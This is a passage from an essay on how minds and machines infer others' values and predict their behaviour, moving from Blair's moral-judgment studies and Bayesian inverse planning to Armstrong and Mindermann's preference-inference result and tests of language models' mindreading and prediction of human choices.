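Later reviews have made Blair's result look less important. In 2018, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined the available studies and found only small links between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment. In 2020, a systematic review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths found little support for the common belief that psychopaths have no conscience.

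The evidence therefore suggests that people with weak moral concern can predict ordinary moral verdicts about as well as others. It does not show that someone with no moral sensibility could. Psychopaths are far less detached than McDowell's outsider, since they differ from other people in degree, dislike being hurt themselves, and have grown up hearing people praise and blame each other.

### Norms without perspective-taking or feelings

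*Imagining Others* (Maibom 2010) questions a related assumption, that people need to imagine others' thoughts and feelings to understand moral norms. Heidi Maibom points out that many people explain why killing is wrong by appealing to God's commands or the natural order. If moral understanding required thinking about the victim's point of view, these people would fail to understand morality at all, rather than just have a mistaken theory of it. She also notes that young children recognize some acts as wrong before they fully understand that other people's thoughts can differ from their own.

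Maibom's main evidence comes from autism. She describes autistic people as having significant difficulty thinking about what others think and feel, yet they are no more likely than people without clinical disorders to behave in grossly immoral ways. The autistic writer Temple Grandin distinguishes acts that are really bad from "sins of the system", such as smoking at school. Grandin does not fully understand why sins of the system are wrong, but she has never questioned why the really bad acts are. Maibom concludes that taking other people's perspectives matters more for being kind and considerate than for obeying norms against harm.

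This shows that people can hold such a norm without reconstructing the thoughts of those it protects, but not that they could hold it without feelings of their own. A child who finds other people's beliefs hard to follow may still be upset when someone gets hurt. Maibom assumes that morality probably requires seeing others as capable of states like pain and fear. By her modest standard, people have moral understanding if they take a norm to be serious, binding on nearly everyone, and not something an authority can change. Blair's task tests roughly this, and someone could pass it without grasping why the norm seems right to others.

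Railton, who has artificial agents in mind, argues that an agent could live by norms without any humanlike feelings. It would need to foresee the results of its actions, assess the harm and benefit to itself and others, make commitments, and regulate its own behavior accordingly. Such agents could negotiate terms of cooperation and keep to them. He thinks emotions such as loyalty and guilt greatly improve human life under norms but do not seem necessary for living by them.

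His evidence is that governments, companies and unions already pursue goals, sign contracts and hold themselves to rules, although they have no unified consciousness or emotions. But people run these organizations, and a company may keep a promise because its managers would be ashamed to break it. The comparison therefore does not show that norms can work where nobody involved feels anything.

Feelings play a larger part in Railton's account of how humans learn morality. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2016) argues that people don't need an innate moral faculty because they can acquire moral understanding through the general learning processes they use for everything else. These processes include simulating what other people experience. In the later paper, he suggests that an artificial system could instead model people's internal states from their behavior and give their goals intrinsic weight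 in its decisions. He compares this to a program that translates "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" without feeling any nostalgia.

On this view, being moved by a value can mean either feeling something about it or giving it weight for its own sake when deciding what to do. The visitor might feel no admiration for filial piety and still change her plans so that her host can visit his mother, because it matters to him. She needs to know what he values to do this, but knowing is not enough, since a con man can know exactly what his victim values and give it no weight.

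## Working out what someone values from what they do

Steve's friend predicts what Steve will do from what Steve believes and wants. A con man sizing up a victim has to infer what she values from what she does. This is harder, because many desires can lead to the same action. A woman who walks past one café to get to another may prefer the second, believe that the first is shut, or want the exercise.

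Inverse planning is a way of making this backward reasoning exact. The observer starts with a prior, which is how likely she thinks each possible goal is before she sees anything. She also has a model of how someone with a given goal chooses what to do. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, then tells her how likely each goal is once she has seen an action:

P(g | a, s) = P(a | g, s) × P(g | s) ÷ Σ (P(a | g′, s) × P(g′ | s))

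Here g is a goal, a is the action and s is the situation, such as where the cafés are. P(g | s) is the prior, and P(a | g, s) is the probability that someone with that goal would take that action. The observer wants to find P(g | a, s), the probability of the goal given the action. Dividing by the sum Σ over every goal she considers, each written g′, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For the choice model, researchers often use the softmax rule, on which people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't:

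P(a | g, s) = exp(β × U(a, g, s)) ÷ Σ exp(β × U(a′, g, s))

U(a, g, s) is the utility of the action to someone with that goal, meaning what she gains from it minus what she loses by it. Exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the parentheses, and the sum covers every action a′ open to her. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably she chooses well. She nearly always takes the best option if β is high, chooses at random if it is zero, and tends to take worse options if it is negative.

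Suppose reaching café A takes 1 unit of time and effort, and reaching café B takes 3. Someone who loves A values a visit to A at 5 units and a visit to B at 2, and someone who loves B does the reverse. The observer thinks the person she is watching is equally likely to love A or B, and then sees that person walk to B.

| | Utility of going to A | Utility of going to B | Chance of walking to B if β = 1 | Chance of walking to B if β = −1 |
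|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves A | 5 − 1 = 4 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Loves B | 2 − 1 = 1 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% |

If β is 1, the probability that she loves B is 0.731 ÷ (0.731 + 0.007), or about 99%. It is this high partly because B is farther away. If both cafés were equally close, it would be about 95%. If she had walked to A instead, the observer could be only 79% sure that she loves A, because a lover of B would also go to A about a quarter of the time to avoid the longer walk.

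If β is −1, someone who loves A would nearly always walk to B, and someone who loves B usually would not. The same walk then makes it only about 21% likely that the woman loves B. The observer reaches the opposite conclusion from the same evidence because she has assumed something different about how the woman chooses.

### How well the method matches people's judgments

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people's judgments fit this kind of calculation. In their first experiment, 16 people watched an alien, shown as a dot, move around a wall towards one of three marked places. The film stopped at various points, and they rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. When the wall had a gap but the alien went around it anyway, people thought the alien less likely to be heading for a place it could have reached sooner through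 the gap. The model gives the same result, because an agent with that goal would probably have taken the shortcut.

The best version of the model, which allowed the alien to change its goal along the way, matched people's average ratings with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a much simpler rule, that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. The rule went wrong mainly when the latest steps could have led to either of two places and only the earlier part of the path favored one of them. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been earlier on. The correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule.

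The third experiment distinguishes the model from the simple rule more clearly. Its 23 participants watched an alien travel to the same goal several times and then predicted its route from a new starting point. If it had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through one spot, people expected it to do so again. A version of the model that allowed for such intermediate goals had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.54 for both the simple rule and the version that had done best in the first two experiments. The researchers therefore needed different assumptions about goals for different experiments, although in each one the assumption that best matched people's judgments also best explained the aliens' movements.

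These aliens could see everything, so nobody had to consider what they believed. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs by showing people simple animations in which a triangle stood for a student looking for lunch. He leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck, but walks past it and around a building to a second parking spot. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. The Mexican truck never appears, but people infer a desire and a false belief together from his path, concluding that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find that truck around the corner.

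Sixteen people judged 73 scenarios of this kind. The model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.91 for what the student wanted and 0.78 for what he had believed. A version that assumed he always knew where the trucks were had a correlation of 0.72 for desires and could not predict the belief ratings. A version that ignored the effort of walking did about as badly, with 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. Julian Jara-Ettinger, who worked on the study, calls the everyday assumption that people weigh the benefits of an action against its drawbacks, such as effort, the "naive utility calculus". The poor results of the version that ignored effort suggest that observers do make this assumption. A rule based only on the direction in which the student moved did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but worst of all on desires, at 0.62.

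In a second experiment, participants saw only the student's path and had to work out where three food carts were. The full model reached 0.91 here too, and none of the alternatives did better than 0.63. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) extended the method to social goals in *Help or Hinder*, so that an observer can infer from an agent's movements whether it is trying to help another agent or get in its way.

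The results are impressive, but they concern short walks by agents who mostly behave sensibly. The researchers also chose the value of β that best fitted people's answers, and the 2017 analysis left out five scenarios in which the student's behavior made no sense as a rational choice. So the studies give good evidence that people interpret sensible behavior by assuming it is sensible, but much less evidence about how they work out what someone values when he is choosing badly.

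### Whose planner the observer uses

The choice model in inverse planning could be part of a theory. The observer may tacitly know that people take efficient routes to what they want, much as Dennett's intentional stance requires. Or she may run her own planning off-line on each possible goal to see which would have led her to take the same route. Baker and colleagues accept that their models fit either account, although one of them, Saxe, had argued against simulation four years earlier. The formulas describe what an observer works out but not the mechanism she uses.

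One way to test whether observers interpret others' routes through a maze with their own planner or with a theory of efficient movement is to measure how they plan their own routes in the same maze and check whether this predicts their interpretations. Suppose an observer likes to keep close to walls even when this takes longer. If she uses her own planner, she should see nothing odd in an alien that does the same. If she applies a theory of efficient movement, she should suspect that the alien wants something near the wall. This test also avoids the collapse argument, because it depends on whether she uses the same planner for herself and the alien, not on whether that planner counts as a tacit theory.

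An observer who uses her own planner can try out goals she doesn't have, so she need not assume that the other person shares her values. For example, an observer who loves A can consider whether the woman loves B. But she still carries over her own way of getting from a goal to an action, including her bad habits of choice.

### Why behavior alone does not settle the question

In the café example, the observer assumed a value for β. Normally she would have to work out from the same behavior both what the woman values and how well the woman chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone cannot determine both. Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. A reward function assigns a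 number to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent values it.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into behavior, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They show that even if an observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation, every reward function would be compatible with that behavior. This is because, for any reward function, there is a possible planner that ignores it and produces exactly what the person does.

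The cafés provide a less artificial case. The woman who loves B dislikes walking and has a β of 1. Suppose a second woman dislikes both cafés, B more than A, but enjoys walking, and tends to choose whatever she likes least. For her, visits to A and B are worth −2 and −5, the walks are worth 1 and 3, and β is −1. The minus signs cancel, so she walks to B as often as the first woman, about 73% of the time. If the rest of her values are reversed too, the two women will have the same probability of making any given choice.

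In the earlier calculation, the observer knew that the woman disliked walking. By watching for many days, the observer could have discovered the sign of β, since a woman with a β of −1 would have gone to B on either 99% or 27% of those days. An observer who can't assume that the woman dislikes walking can't work out the sign this way.

Most people would dismiss the second woman as far-fetched, but Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better, does not justify doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. By this measure, the second woman is hardly more complex than the first, because a programmer can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs, one to the reward function and one to the planner. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their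 exact opposite.

Other strange explanations are about as simple as any explanation could be. One is that the woman values nothing and just follows fixed habits. Another is that at every moment she values doing exactly what she is doing, so she never makes a mistake. Any full account of her values and her planner must contain enough information to generate her behavior, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behavior. These two accounts contain almost nothing beyond that information. An account most people would find reasonable must also specify her biases. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of those people has to include the size of each effect.

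Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable account is more complex than the strange ones. They point out that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that individuals change their minds about it, so any particular account depends on many choices that behavior does not settle. If the conjecture is wrong, the reasonable account might be as simple as the strange ones, but it would still be no simpler than its opposite. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right account is very short, but she would first have to know which account was right.

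All these explanations lead to the same predictions, so an observer could foresee everything the woman will ever do and still not know what she values. This matters most to someone who wants to help her, because a helper needs to know whether the walk to B was a success or a mistake. Without assumptions about the planner, the helper can never rule out doing at least half as much damage, by the woman's own values, as the worst possible mistake would.

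### What people share

Yet people constantly judge what others want and when they are choosing badly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and which choices are reasonable, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. In a later forum post, *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong attributes them to an "empathy module". He thinks this module is much the same in everyone and gives similar results whether people apply it to others or to themselves, which is why they can roughly agree on what people want.

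People also attribute motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market. Armstrong argues that a weaker module would make fewer of these mistakes but more mistakes about human beings. He takes this as a sign that the module is a product of human evolution rather than pure logic. He expects that if we met aliens, we and they would misjudge each other's motives, however much information each side had.

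The name "empathy module" suggests simulation, but an innate theory of the kind Leslie and Carruthers propose could supply the same assumptions. The proof requires only that the assumptions come from somewhere other than the behavior itself, so they need not be innate.

One way to infer what someone values from their behaviour is to use knowledge of how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who look for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer them together with the person's preferences. Suppose that a woman always stops at café A when she passes it, but takes a different street when she plans her route in advance. Such a model could infer that A tempts her and that she would rather not go. Another method starts with a planner that chooses almost rationally and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic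 mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first attempt. But the first method needs a list of likely biases, and the second needs the assumption that people are closer to being rational than to being perverse. That assumption is surely right, but nobody could derive it from behaviour alone.

The observer can also use what the woman says, for example that she wants to go to B. But speech is behavior too, and someone perverse enough to choose the café she likes least might also say the opposite of what she wants, so the observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say. People can also be sincerely wrong about their preferences, as the participants in the choice-blindness experiment were when they explained why they preferred faces they had rejected.

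A commenter on Armstrong's post thinks that aliens with plenty of other information about human life could learn what it is to want something from labelled examples, just as people learn what a doorknob is from a few clear cases. One example might be that a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do it. The aliens would have to understand the physical world roughly as we do, but they would not need motives or biases like ours. Armstrong replies that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas motives are interpretations that people put on agents, and that two very different interpretations can be equally valid.

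Armstrong is right that the labels add something behavior does not contain, since whoever provides them also provides the missing assumptions. But the commenter's proposal weakens the claim that an observer needs the human module. The aliens could learn from our judgments about what people want without reaching those judgments as we do, just as the foreign visitor could learn from her hosts which acts show filial piety. Their concept might differ from ours in unusual cases, but the commenter points out that people often have no clear answer in those cases either.

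Looking inside the person may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker with Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. An observer who could follow the process in her brain might be able to tell whether she reached the decision by thinking about the cards or about Bob. The observer would first have to know which brain activity represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner. Armstrong adds in his post that even complete knowledge of the process would not determine Alice's values without further assumptions. Bodily signs such as a racing heart raise the same difficulty. A heart can race with hope or with dread, and to learn which pattern goes with which feeling, researchers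 need cases in which they already know what someone felt, usually because that person told them.

### Using one's own rewards as the guide

An observer can also take the missing assumptions from her own case. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that does this. Its example is someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice. When she sees another person enjoying liquorice, she can't relate to it directly, but she can imagine that he is eating chocolate and assume that he enjoys the liquorice as much as she would enjoy chocolate.

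The program learns to play a simple game in which it collects pellets of one color while another player, whose way of playing is fixed, collects pellets of a different color. To understand the other player, the program starts with the scene as that player sees it and changes as little as it can until the program itself would make the same move. This usually means recoloring the other player's pellets to match the program's own. The program then estimates what the move is worth to the other player by evaluating the altered scene with a copy of its own value function, which estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring. The reward for the move itself is this value minus the discounted value of the best move that follows.

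EMOTE's method is close to simulation as Goldman describes it, since the program adjusts the inputs, runs its own mechanism on them and attributes the output to someone else. It avoids the egocentric error built into an earlier method, which applied the learner's value function to the other agent without adjusting anything and so assumed that both had the same values.

EMOTE arrives at a single reward function, where other methods allow many, only because its designers assume that the two players are "analogous", meaning that for everything one of them values, the other values something about as much. They also assume that the other player makes the moves that are best for it. If that player preferred bad moves, EMOTE would infer the wrong values, just as the observer in the café example misreads the woman by wrongly assuming a β of 1. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's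 sense, though here they take the form of a comparison with oneself.

In one game, the designers made the program count the inferred rewards of two other players partly as its own, to test whether it would leave them more of their pellets. A program that counted only its own rewards took an average of 2.38 pellets from one of these players. Two versions of EMOTE took 1.88 and 1.75, but two of the three older methods took 1.87 and 1.90, so EMOTE's advantage was small at best. Its estimates were more consistent, though. In two other games, the program could press a button to open a door for the other player. An older method inferred a large reward for pressing the button in one layout and a slight penalty in the other, while EMOTE's estimates were similar in both. But when one of the other player's pellets was behind the door, EMOTE sometimes mistakenly inferred that the player valued the button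 in front of the door, although only the program could use it.

Senadeera and colleagues expect the method to work poorly if the other agent's goals are more complex than the learner's or unlike any of them, for example if one collects things and the other explores. The same limit applies to a person who relies on her own values to understand a stranger's. An observer who uses inverse planning can only infer goals that she has included in her prior, but these can be unlike any of her own, as long as she can describe them.

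## Artificial systems that predict people

Inverse planning still requires a model of how the other person chooses. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Sympathetic Minds*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, that human beings have to use their own brains as this model and that an artificial system would not. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A human brain is so complex that nobody could work out a good model of one from scratch, as people worked out how gravity or a car behaves, within a lifetime.
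2. Each person does have something very similar to other people's brains, namely her own, and she can make it behave like theirs to get predictions.
3. A brain can't quickly rewire itself, so she can't turn part of it into a separate model of someone else and then turn it back.
4. A computer program can move its resources from one job to another at will, so an AI could run a separate model of a person, using different algorithms if those suit the person better.
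5. Putting its own mind into the other's state would risk mixing up the two.
6. So an AI does not need to use itself as the model, and has a reason not to.

Theory-theorists would reject the first premise, at least for everyday predictions. A friend can predict Steve's trip to the store from a few facts about what Steve wants and believes, without a model of his brain. The fourth premise also doesn't explain how an AI would get a model of a person. Spare computing power lets it run one, but the difficulty for humans was finding one. Yudkowsky has in mind an AI that understands intelligence in general terms, which assumes the AI has already learned much of what it needs.

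In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) proposes that a machine with no evidence about someone should simulate that person with its own thinking process, because children seem to start this way and a machine needs some starting point. But a child's first guess tends to be good because she resembles the people around her. A machine that thinks quite differently from people would do better to start from what it knows about people in general.

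It isn't clear whether Yudkowsky's separate model would be a theory or a simulation. If it derived Steve's behavior from generalizations about people, it would be a theory. If it went through states like Steve's, it would resemble the model airplane in Stich and Nichols's analogy. Even then, it wouldn't count as a simulation if simulation is defined as reuse, because the AI would have built the model to predict Steve and would not use it to make its own decisions. Heal thought that using a "spare mind" like this made little philosophical difference, but it makes a large difference here because an AI with a spare mind would not itself have to be anything like Steve.

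### Whether a detailed model would have a mind

A spare mind might be someone. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI might do to conscious beings inside its own computations, for example by creating detailed simulations of people to predict them and then deleting the simulations. The worry rests on a short argument:

1. Whether something has a mind depends on how its internal states are organized, not on what it is made of.
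2. A detailed enough model of Steve would have states organized like his.
3. So the model would have a mind, and if it could suffer, its suffering would matter morally.

The philosopher John Searle rejected the first premise. He saw no more reason to think that a computer simulation of a mind would understand anything than that a simulation of a rainstorm would make anyone wet. But a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and philosophers disagree about whether a simulated mind would likewise be a real mind.

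The second premise applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because most predictions need little detail. The onlooker who predicted in five steps that Rosa would buy a newspaper did not create a second Rosa. A model that copied Steve's brain cell by cell would satisfy the premise, but nobody knows how much less detailed a model could be and still be a person. In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested looking for a test that could identify some computations as definitely not people, even if it left many others undecided.

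People who simulate others don't face this problem. If Steve's friend imagines his disappointment and feels a little of it, the feeling is hers. An AI that ran a separate model of Steve would keep the disappointment out of its own mind, but the model might feel it.

### Mindreading tests for machines

In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built a small separate model of this kind, but for simple artificial agents rather than people. Their network was trained on the behavior of agents moving around grids, and it learned to predict what a new agent would do from a few examples of its behavior. Some agents could see only nearby squares. When an object that one of them was seeking moved while out of its view, the network predicted that the agent would go to the old location. The network did not move around the grid, so it had no planner of its own to reuse. This is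 a clear case of predicting mistaken behavior without using one's own decision-making, but the agents were far simpler than people.

Most later work has tested large language models, which companies first train to predict the next piece of text in huge amounts of human writing. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 scored 93% on false-belief tasks. For a later paper, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, which the models could not have memorized. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-olds do.

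Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that such successes could be fragile. In one standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original tasks but failed altered ones like this. A child who understood why the label misled people would not make that mistake. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that many open-source models still fail when testers make trivial changes to a task, and that models that answer questions about beliefs well may not use those beliefs well when they act.

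In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) designed a game in which players have to act on what others know. Two teams of two watch objects move between containers while people enter and leave a room. The player being tested then learns who must name the contents of one container. He can give up half a point to tell someone what is in it or to ask someone, or he can pass and lose nothing. If his teammate has to answer, he should tell her if she missed a change, but if she saw everything, he would lose half a point unnecessarily by telling her. A player who always did the same thing would be right half the time.

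Ackerman tested 28 models and 10 people, and the people did well throughout. When models had to answer at once, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, but some newer ones matched the people at noticing what a teammate had missed. When models could write out their reasoning first, the best were almost always right. Adding irrelevant events to the story had little effect on models that answered at once, but adding changes in what someone knew made them less accurate. This suggests that the newer models kept track of who knew what rather than just recognizing a familiar kind of story.

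Winning against an opponent is weaker evidence of mindreading than it looks. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the player. GPT-5's earnings were similar to those of the 67 human players. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points per round, but 27.8 when the researchers made it predict the employer's choice first and then gave it the best reply to that prediction.

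The same change raised DeepSeek's average from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than guesses and Gemini's were worse, so neither earned more by predicting the employer better. Groups that switched choices more often tended to earn more, and the new procedure may have helped by making the models switch more often. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, however, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent's sophistication, and it outperformed people. Those opponents were also algorithms, so neither game tested whether the models could predict people.

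### Predicting what people actually do

Models do less well with real people. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on records of economic games and a 50-question personality survey with five possible answers per question. Given a person's other 49 answers, the best model, Claude Opus 5, predicted the missing one correctly 49.0% of the time. Given only facts such as age, race and gender, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was correct 32.4% of the time. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. When models saw a player's earlier moves in a game, the best model's prediction of the next move was off by an average of 17.7 points on a 100-point scale.

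These figures have no human comparison, and a friend given the same 49 answers might do no better. The kind of error is more informative. The leading general-purpose models got the population's average roughly right but made people too similar, and their predicted answers had only 53% to 70% of the real spread.

Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, does better on this point. They trained it further on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted new participants better than specialized models of thinking in almost every experiment. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it reproduced 93% of the human spread and ranked second of the 20 models at matching whole populations. But it ranked 18th at predicting individuals, so reproducing how much people vary is evidently not enough to predict what a particular person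 will do.

Centaur's critics object more to the claim that it models human thought than to its accuracy. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behavior without cognition because it proposes no mechanism, and suggests that it would fit almost any data with regular patterns, human or not. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes the claim that Centaur covers human behavior in general. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines a task in which some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever earned a reward last time. Centaur reproduces the human mix of these strategies without any explicit mechanism for planning ahead.

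A network might have learned such a mechanism without anyone designing it, so the lack of an explicit one proves little. If the critics are right, though, they have supplied evidence that a system can predict people's choices, including poor ones, by a process quite unlike the one people use to make them.

Everyday behavior over long periods is even harder to predict. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes tests of models on the activity logs of real users. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall. On yes-or-no actions such as liking or sharing, most models had F1 scores, which penalize both false alarms and misses, of no more than 40%. The simulated users were too active and unrealistically positive and polite, and the models had trouble imitating the hostility of a dissatisfied user.

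### Moral verdicts and values

Language models may be weaker evidence than they first appear against McDowell's claim that an outsider would have trouble extending a moral concept to new cases. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 morally relevant acts with people's average ratings, and found a correlation of 0.95. Some of these acts may have appeared in the model's training text. When the acts vary widely, a model can also achieve a high correlation mostly by distinguishing serious wrongs, such as murder, from minor ones, such as rudeness. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the model predicts judgments about acts that people disagree on.

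The average also depends on who is asked. The same year, Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in many countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. A user who doesn't specify a country is therefore likely to get answers that reflect the values of people culturally close to the United States. The researchers did not ask GPT to predict any particular country's answers, so the result does not measure its knowledge of other cultures.

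People are much easier to predict once they have explained themselves. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues conducted two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered a long survey of attitudes as that person. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, and sometimes changed their answers. The model matched their answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced them two weeks later. The interviews provided much information that behavior alone does not, such as what people valued and which of their choices they regretted.

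A model's own verdict can be a poor guide to people's verdicts. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) concerns people's habit of condemning someone for a judgment based on group statistics while making the same kind of judgment themselves. GPT-4o and Claude showed the same habit but were harsher than the 348 people in the comparison. When rating how just the person was, Claude gave a median of 1, compared with 3 for people. Someone who used Claude's ratings to predict public opinion would expect far more condemnation than people expressed.

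Like the foreign visitor predicting her hosts' verdicts, models can therefore often predict people's verdicts, especially where most people agree. These studies don't test whether a model grasps why a verdict seems right to those who give it. They also can't show whether a model extends a concept by finding a pattern in the acts, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect, or by relying on the many verdicts in its training text.

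### Expecting people to be too rational

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a more systematic error. The study used 9,831 choices between gambles that many people had already made. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. People often choose the gamble with the lower expected value, and their choices correlated at only 0.48 with the rule of always taking the higher one. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule and only 0.61 with people's real choices.

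People make a similar mistake about each other. In another test, the models were given the set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices. So the model interpreted behavior almost exactly as people do, by assuming that it was sensible, and had apparently learned how people think about each other, including their mistakes. Oddly, GPT-4o's predictions were closer to people's real choices when Liu and colleagues asked it what monkeys would choose.

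Models also overestimate how rational people are in the "beauty contest", a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is closest to a fraction, often two-thirds, of the average. Perfectly rational players who all expected each other to be rational would choose 0, but real players usually choose much higher numbers. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had language models play this game. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models tested. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models often lost because they played "too smart", whether their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists.

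It is less certain that the newest models make the same mistake. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 won 16% of its beauty contests against recorded human players and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%, but these figures don't show whether the models guessed too low or too high. Other recent studies concern what models choose for themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99.2% of the time when it was worth more on average than a sure amount, and 2.6% of the time when it was worth less. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 83.5% and 10.8%. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise reports that models that reason before answering maximize expected gains unless instructed otherwise. But Bini and Jin (2026) found that as models became more advanced, their answers became more human-like in tasks about preferences, while in tasks about beliefs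 the advanced models were often rational.

If current models predict people's choices from the choices they would make themselves, their predictions will still overstate how rational people are. If they use separate knowledge about people instead, they could choose rationally themselves and still correctly predict that others won't.

### Whether a language model simulates

Simulation as reuse requires a mechanism whose original job is something other than predicting people. A language model that has only been pretrained has no such mechanism, because it was trained to predict what people write. When it continues a story about Steve, it is doing the task it was trained for rather than reusing a mechanism built for another task. It also has no preferences of its own to set aside, and can continue a miser's diary as easily as a saint's.

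Companies then train the model further to answer as one character, a helpful assistant with fairly stable manners and opinions. After that, the model makes something like choices of its own, and it could predict a person by starting from what the assistant would do. Several of the errors described above would then be egocentric. Models portray people as more polite, rational and alike than they are, and the assistant is itself polite, reasons carefully and gives much the same answer each time.

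But these errors have other possible causes. People's writing about themselves may be more rational than their behavior, and a system that tries to be right about each individual will tend to give the typical answer too often. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same model before and after its training as an assistant. They could also change the assistant's own choices and see whether its predictions about other people change too, as the friend's would if she predicted by simulation and an accident made her more cautious. *Sparks of Rationality* shifts models' choices by inducing emotions in them, so a method for changing those choices already exists.

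A result from Huang and colleagues suggests that models can predict a population in at least two ways. They can answer repeatedly as individual people, or state what percentage of people would give each answer. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated percentages. Centaur showed the opposite pattern, ranking second when it answered as individuals and last when it stated percentages. So some systems can imitate people well without being able to describe them well, while others describe people better than they imitate them. This resembles the difference between simulation and theory, although a model that answers as an individual need not be reusing any process of its own.

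Prompts that ask a model to take someone's perspective seem to favor simulation. In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) split false-belief questions into two steps. The model first listed the events the character knew about, then answered from that list alone. On one set of false-belief questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 87.75%, compared with 74.25% when it reasoned step by step. Asking GPT-3.5 to do both steps in a single prompt, including imagining that it was the character, helped much less.

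The second step is close to Gordon's account, because the model works from the world as the character takes it to be. But a human simulator still knows the facts the character lacked and has to set them aside, while the model doesn't have to, because the shortened story leaves them out. The first step could just as well be theory, since listing what the character knows requires the assumption that people don't see what happens after they leave the room.

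*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that models use the same internal "slot" for what a character believes and for what is true, and keep the two apart by controlling which information goes where. They also use this slot for beliefs about other people's beliefs. This is a kind of reuse, since the same mechanism represents both the facts and someone's mistaken beliefs about them. The finding doesn't show that a model predicts a person's decisions by running the process that produces its own.

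### What models can tell about themselves

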